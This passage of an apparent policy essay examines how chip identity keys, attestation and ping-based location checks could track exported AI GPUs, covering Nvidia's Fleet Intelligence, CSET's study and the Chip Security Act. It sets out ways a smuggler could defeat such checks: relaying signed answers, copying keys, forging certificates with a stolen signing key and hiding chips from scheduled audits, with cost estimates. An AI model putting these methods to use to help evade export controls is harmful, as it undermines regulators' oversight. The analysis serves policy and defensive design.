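Precautions against replay do not stop relaying. Nvidia's attestation service stores a GPU's nonces for 24 hours and rejects any it has already processed, according to Nertney. A relayed answer passes this check because it contains a new nonce every time.

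The same gap affects processors. Google publishes the firmware that its protected virtual machines use, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that anyone could run it on a TDX server in a basement. The resulting quote would look like one from a Google data centre. Checking it against Google's public records of its own processors would expose such a machine, but not a Google server that had been moved elsewhere and was still listed in those records.

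A relay adds travel time. If the GPU is 1,000 kilometres farther away than it should be, the question and answer travel an extra 2,000 kilometres in total, which takes at least 10 milliseconds in optical fibre. A regulator could detect this delay only if it knew the GPU's signing time to within a few milliseconds. The check would also fail against a copied key, because someone holding the copy could answer from the registered site.

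The TPM check in *Proof of Cloud* would not catch a smuggler who moved the whole server, because the TPM would move with it.

### A compromised signing authority

As in the earlier example of the false network cards, someone who stole a vendor's signing key could certify chips that never existed. So could a dishonest employee with access to the key. If a registry accepted every new identity with a valid certificate chain, a company could use such certificates to register 1,000 imaginary GPUs and submit their answers in place of answers from real GPUs it had sold.

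A regulator could detect invented keys by checking them against a list made before the theft. Nvidia could supply this list by giving the regulator each GPU's public key at shipment. This is more difficult with AMD's processors, because their public key changes with the firmware. A thief could issue a certificate that combined a real hardware ID with a false key, and the regulator would have to ask AMD which key was right.

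Recovery would be slow, because the vendor would have to revoke the authority and reissue certificates for all the genuine chips certified under it. Meanwhile, a regulator with its own list of public keys could still recognise those chips.

Intel and AMD can compute many of their processors' keys from stored device secrets, so a leak of either company's records could let someone copy thousands of keys at once. The essay also suggests, while acknowledging that this is speculative, that a government could compel a chipmaker to hand over such secrets without telling anyone. A foreign government asked to rely on a registry of American chips might still want that concern addressed.

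| Failure | What the registry records | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied key | The right identity at the right site, although the chip is gone | A second sighting, a physical count, a test of the hardware |
| Relay | The right identity, apparently at the right site | Response times, a second sighting, a physical count |
| Compromised authority | Chips that do not exist | A comparison with the maker's production list |

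### The cost at the scale of thousands of chips

A stolen key harms cloud customers far more than it harms a registry. A thief with a single Intel attestation key (PCK) can forge quotes for any number of machines, and the customers who receive them will accept them as genuine. But all of those quotes carry the same platform ID (PPID), so a registry would count them as one machine. A smuggler trying to hide 500 missing GPUs would therefore need 500 different keys.

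Suppose, using invented figures, that someone found a way to copy an Nvidia identity key and that it took a technician four hours per GPU. Copying the keys of 500 GPUs would take 2,000 hours and cost $100,000 at $50 an hour. At the 2025 H20 price of $11,400, the chips would be worth $5.7 million, so the labour would add less than 2 per cent. If the method ruined one chip in ten, the loss would be another $570,000. Having to copy keys one chip at a time would therefore be a real barrier only if the method often destroyed the chip, needed a rare laboratory or took far longer than the attacks on Intel's processors. Finding the method is probably the larger obstacle, but it has to be done only once.

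Relaying costs even less. A GPU's report and certificates probably take up around 10 kilobytes, so a month's answers from 500 GPUs would total about 5 megabytes. One inexpensive computer could relay them, and adding another 5,000 GPUs would cost almost nothing.

A signature is therefore much better evidence that a particular GPU exists than of where it is. A claim about location also needs a visit or a reliable timing measurement. Claims about which software a suspect is running are weaker still, because they depend on the processor keys that researchers have already extracted with $1,000 of equipment.

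Chuang and colleagues recommend that services accept only processors known to be in physically secure places, and several blockchain projects are adopting versions of this. A list of approved places keeps out strangers who have stolen hardware or run it in a basement, but it gives no protection when the suspect's own building is on the list.

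## Who controls the checking, and are these identities used to track chips?

Chipmakers control most of what a verifier needs, although anyone with a copy of the root certificate can check a signature on their own. Nvidia has also begun to use its GPUs' identities to help locate them. Its tracking software was optional when it came out in December 2025. In November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the software for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs.

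### What a regulator can check without the chipmaker

Suppose an inspector visits a data centre with a laptop that has no Internet connection. The laptop holds Nvidia's root certificate and a list of the public keys of the GPUs that should be there. With the owner's help, the inspector can verify a fresh signature from each GPU and check that its key is on the list, without Nvidia learning of the visit.

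Other parts of the check depend on the chipmaker to different degrees.

| What the regulator needs | Does it work offline? | What the vendor could see | What the vendor could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root certificate | Yes, from a saved copy | Nothing after the download | Nothing after the download |
| Signature on a fresh nonce | Yes | Nothing | Nothing |
| Revocation status | Until the saved copy expires, after about a day for Nvidia and 30 days for Intel | For Nvidia, which GPU someone is checking | A current answer |
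| Reference values | Yes, for firmware already released | Which versions are in use | Values for new firmware |
| New certificates after a firmware update | No for Intel and AMD, while Nvidia's GPUs sign their own | Which processor needs one | The certificate |
| List of device keys, printed serial numbers and first buyers | Yes, once the regulator has it | Nothing after delivery | The whole list |

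A regulator that only wants to count chips could do without the daily services for long periods. It also has little use for reference values, since a GPU with unapproved firmware still counts toward the total. The list of keys, serial numbers and buyers is much harder to replace.

If the vendor also runs the verifier, as Nvidia does in its cloud attestation service, it sees the full report and decides the result. The US government could probably order Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which are all American companies, to keep supplying a regulator. Another government would have less leverage, because it would depend on companies that the US government could order to stop.

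### How the delay of a signed answer limits distance

A chip's signed answer can help locate it if the verifier measures how long the answer takes to arrive. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a network of "landmark" servers in data centres around the world. A landmark sends the chip a message, the chip replies, and the landmark calculates the farthest away the chip could be. GPS is a poor alternative because its signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and an owner can fake them.

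The limit is

*d* ≤ *v* × (*t* − *p*) ÷ 2

where *d* is the distance to the chip, *v* is the speed of the signal, *t* is the time between sending the message and receiving the answer, and *p* is the time the chip takes to sign. The division by two is there because the signal travels both ways.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a valid answer after 12 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so even if the chip signed instantly, it is at most 200 × 12 ÷ 2 = 1,200 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not there. It could be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, and to find out, a regulator would need landmarks in those cities too. A private radio link carries signals about 50% faster than fibre, which would raise the limit to 1,800 kilometres, still short of Hainan.

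The signature stops another computer in Singapore from answering in the chip's place, unless that computer has a copy of the chip's key. Relaying the message to a chip in China doesn't help a smuggler, because the detour increases *t*.

Signing time is a practical difficulty. If the chip needs 15 milliseconds to sign, the answer arrives after 27 milliseconds, and a regulator who ignores signing time gets a limit of 2,700 kilometres, which includes part of southern China. Subtracting the 15 milliseconds brings the limit back to 1,200 kilometres. But an owner who found a way to make the chip sign in 5 milliseconds could keep it up to 1,000 kilometres beyond that limit without being detected.

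The method also can't prove that a chip is far away. A fast answer proves that the chip is near, but a slow one may be caused by distance or by a busy network.

All of this requires a chip that can sign. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* expects location checks to use the remote attestation already in advanced chips, and notes that developers have demonstrated the delay method on H100s. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by ASF and GeoComply (which sells location-checking services), also lists a way to verify the chip's identity as a requirement, along with a set of trusted servers. The H100 demonstration doesn't show whether Hopper GPUs could take part outside confidential computing mode.

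### What CSET found

The most thorough assessment of these checks is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University. It evaluates location methods on whether their results can be verified, how accurate and secure they are, and how easily an authority can repeat them.

CSET rates delay measurements and physical inspections as the best of the methods it compared. It considers delay measurements, which it calls "ping-based" verification, more robust than other remote location methods, inventory software, video inspections or having owners post their chips to an inspector. They also cost less than physical inspections as the number of chips grows. CSET therefore favours one central ping-based system, with inspectors following up its leads.

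CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), was more optimistic, estimating that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's system also needs inspectors, which may account for part of the difference.

CSET expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that their shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention. This fits the arithmetic above, because a missing or slow response from a chip gives an inspector little more than a reason to visit.

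CSET also argues that a single body should know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and report any chip that is elsewhere. That body could be the chipmaker, a trusted third party or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. CSET would have a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chipmaker has such a conflict because any diverted chip it reports may have been sold to a customer it wants to keep.

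The plan assumes that each chip has its own identity, which stays with it after a sale. Vendor-signed certificates provide this identity for Nvidia's recent GPUs. For the chips whose identities are unclear, which account for about a third of AI computing power, a regulator might have to rely on the inspections alone.

Under CSET's proposal, companies would choose their own methods at first, and BIS could make the best ones compulsory after a trial period. IAPS recommended combining delay measurements with a central chip registry. The regulator can use the measurements to estimate where a chip is and the registry to look up where it should be.

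### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the first large system to combine these identities with location. In December 2025, before its release, Reuters described it as an optional software update that would use the GPUs' confidential computing features (carried in The Standard as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*). According to The American Bazaar, it times communication with servers run by Nvidia to estimate a GPU's location. An Nvidia official said its accuracy was comparable to other Internet-based location services, which suggests that it can identify a GPU's country but not its building.

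Nvidia designed the software to help companies with many GPUs monitor their performance, and location was originally a by-product. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) lists three uses that Nvidia advertised in May 2026: mapping a customer's GPUs around the world, monitoring their health, and cryptographically checking their integrity. The integrity checks are almost certainly attestation. The software is free and open source, so customers can see what it collects, but Nvidia owns the service behind it.

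Fleet Intelligence has become less optional. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. The announcement describes the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, relays Bloomberg's view that this was a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

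These identities are now used to track chips, but on a small scale. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 GPUs, about 1.5 per cent of the 6.8 million H100, H200 and Blackwell GPUs that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia had sold by October 2025. Nvidia has sold many more since. The new requirement does not cover American cloud companies or firms that buy GPUs for their own use, and a smuggler's front company could claim to be buying for its own use.

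The software also depends on the customer running it. If a neocloud left some of its GPUs out, Nvidia would have to compare the map with its own sales records to notice the gap, and then send someone to inspect the site. Nvidia already visits customers' sites after delivery to confirm that products are where they should be.

Nvidia now makes the chip, certifies its key, supplies the tracking software and runs the servers that time the answers. CSET wanted to avoid this concentration, but it also made the system quick to set up, because Nvidia already had all the parts.

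### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would legally require location checks for exported chips. It was introduced in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main passages of that version. The revised bill defines a chip security mechanism as a "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism", and its first example is a periodic audit or inventory at the buyer's approved site.

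This definition is broad enough that an exporter might comply without using device certificates. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) lists the options as inspections, ping-based location signals and company attestations. "Attestations" here seems to mean a company's written assurances, not signed reports from a chip. The Commerce Department would decide which options are enough. An audit that compared serial-number stickers with an invoice could qualify, despite the sticker-swapping alleged in the Super Micro case.

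The committee's version sets these deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a mechanism that can reliably show illegal diversion, as far as practicable | 1 year after the Act becomes law |
| Companies must report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is not diverted, or when there is evidence of tampering | A final rule within 1 year |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | 2 years |
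| Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms | Up to 2 years after the assessment |

The reporting rule may matter most for a registry, because the company would have to explain any chip that went too long without communicating. The Act would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. That record would be close to the registry entry that the certificates lack. The Act would not cover chips that stay in the United States.

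Rehman makes a good practical objection to the word "periodic". An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can borrow chips for the day or move incriminating ones out. Signatures would expose the borrowed chips, but only a surprise visit would catch the ones moved out.

As of mid-November 2026, the Act had not become law. It was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Rehman wrote on 18 November that negotiations were continuing and that the final text was due in December. Opponents were still trying to keep the Act out of the defence bill. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the bill should not include provisions that harm the chip industry.

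### Is it feasible? The industry's answer and Foster's

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor and former chip designer, gave MIT Technology Review a different account, published on 12 November 2026 as *Nvidia privately confirmed it could track chips to fight smuggling*. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Foster recalled that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this."

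Foster is the only source for those conversations. He said that Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. But less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would require location software for some customers. That makes it hard to argue that Nvidia cannot locate its own GPUs when the owner cooperates.

The association's objection is stronger in other cases. It speaks for many chipmakers, and some of their accelerators may have no identity that an outsider can check. "Untested" is also fair if it refers to owners who are trying to cheat, because Fleet Intelligence has not been publicly shown to withstand them. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published in Tech Policy Press, argues more broadly that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little without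 context. A GPU that never leaves Singapore can still do work for a customer in China over the Internet, and no location check would reveal this. The Commerce Department tried to address such use in November 2026 with separate rules on remote access.

Nvidia has also questioned whether enough chips are diverted to justify tracking them. In October 2026 it told MIT Technology Review that governments and the media had found only "insignificant diversion" of its products. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was less dismissive when he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

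### China's questions about the H20

Chinese regulators raised the possibility of tracking before Nvidia had released any tool for it. At the end of July 2025 they summoned the company over alleged security risks in the H20, the slower chip it made for China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that they were concerned about "tracking and positioning" capabilities. Days later a senior US official said Washington was exploring software or physical changes to make chips easier to locate, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Nvidia denied that the H20 had tracking functions.

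The denial is consistent with how device certificates work. As a Hopper chip, the H20 almost certainly has an identity key, but the key does nothing until software requests a signature and sends it over a network. This method cannot locate a chip if its Chinese owner does not install the software or blocks the connection. The regulators' worry was still reasonable, because Nvidia had working location software for its GPUs within about four months, and nothing in the H20's hardware would obviously prevent that software from working on it.

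A country-level check on an H20 that Nvidia sold legally to a company in Beijing would show only that the chip was in China, not whether it was in a commercial data centre or a military one across the city.

### Backdoors and kill switches

Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes Nvidia as writing that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could find and use them. If an attacker stole the signing key for a control that turns off GPUs remotely, they could use it to turn off a hospital's GPU.

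The bill's supporters reply that a location check cannot turn anything off. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group for AI safety legislation, writes that the check would only confirm a chip's approximate region. On GPUs that can already sign reports, it would need more software and a network connection, but no new circuit or secret access. Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China* notes the industry's concern that tracking could give hackers new points of attack. Sites that keep their servers off the Internet could use audits instead.

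Nvidia's objection applies much better to what Foster wants next. In 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. He now plans a bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check that the licence is valid before the chip can connect. This would in effect give whoever controls the licences a kill switch for the chips. A signed identity would be useful because the licence has to name a particular GPU, but an identity alone cannot enforce the licence.

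### Customers' privacy

The CAIS Action Fund answers the privacy objection by pointing out that operators already record each GPU's power use and temperature, which can reveal when a company is training a model, and that a chip's approximate region is less sensitive. This is a fair comparison of the data, but it leaves out who receives it. A cloud company keeps the data it collects from monitoring its own GPUs, whereas a location report goes to someone else, who can use a permanent identifier to link reports over several years.

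The group also stresses that companies, not the government, would prove where their chips are. But under the committee's version of the bill, Commerce could keep its own record of every exported chip's location and user. CSET's independent operator would limit what Nvidia learns about its customers, but it would need rules on how long to keep the data and who could see it.

### Would buyers go elsewhere?

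In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups warned Congress that the requirements were burdensome and might "come at too great a cost and without achieving its stated goals." Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* warns that although the US government wants the rest of the world to build on American technology, foreign governments may distrust chips that report to an American company. If enough of them bought elsewhere, the tracking would cover fewer and fewer chips. Other countries could also demand tracking in products they sell to Americans.

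Buyers don't yet have many alternatives to American chips. Huawei's chips made up only about 4 per cent of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. Location reports can also make American chips easier to buy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that owners could reduce paperwork by using the reports as evidence that they have not passed chips to restricted companies.

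Some sellers already see it that way. The November 2026 rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the rules were a new hurdle for honest customers who had already passed screening. But he said that if promising to install Fleet Intelligence would help his customers get approval, "then, by all means, we're going to do it."
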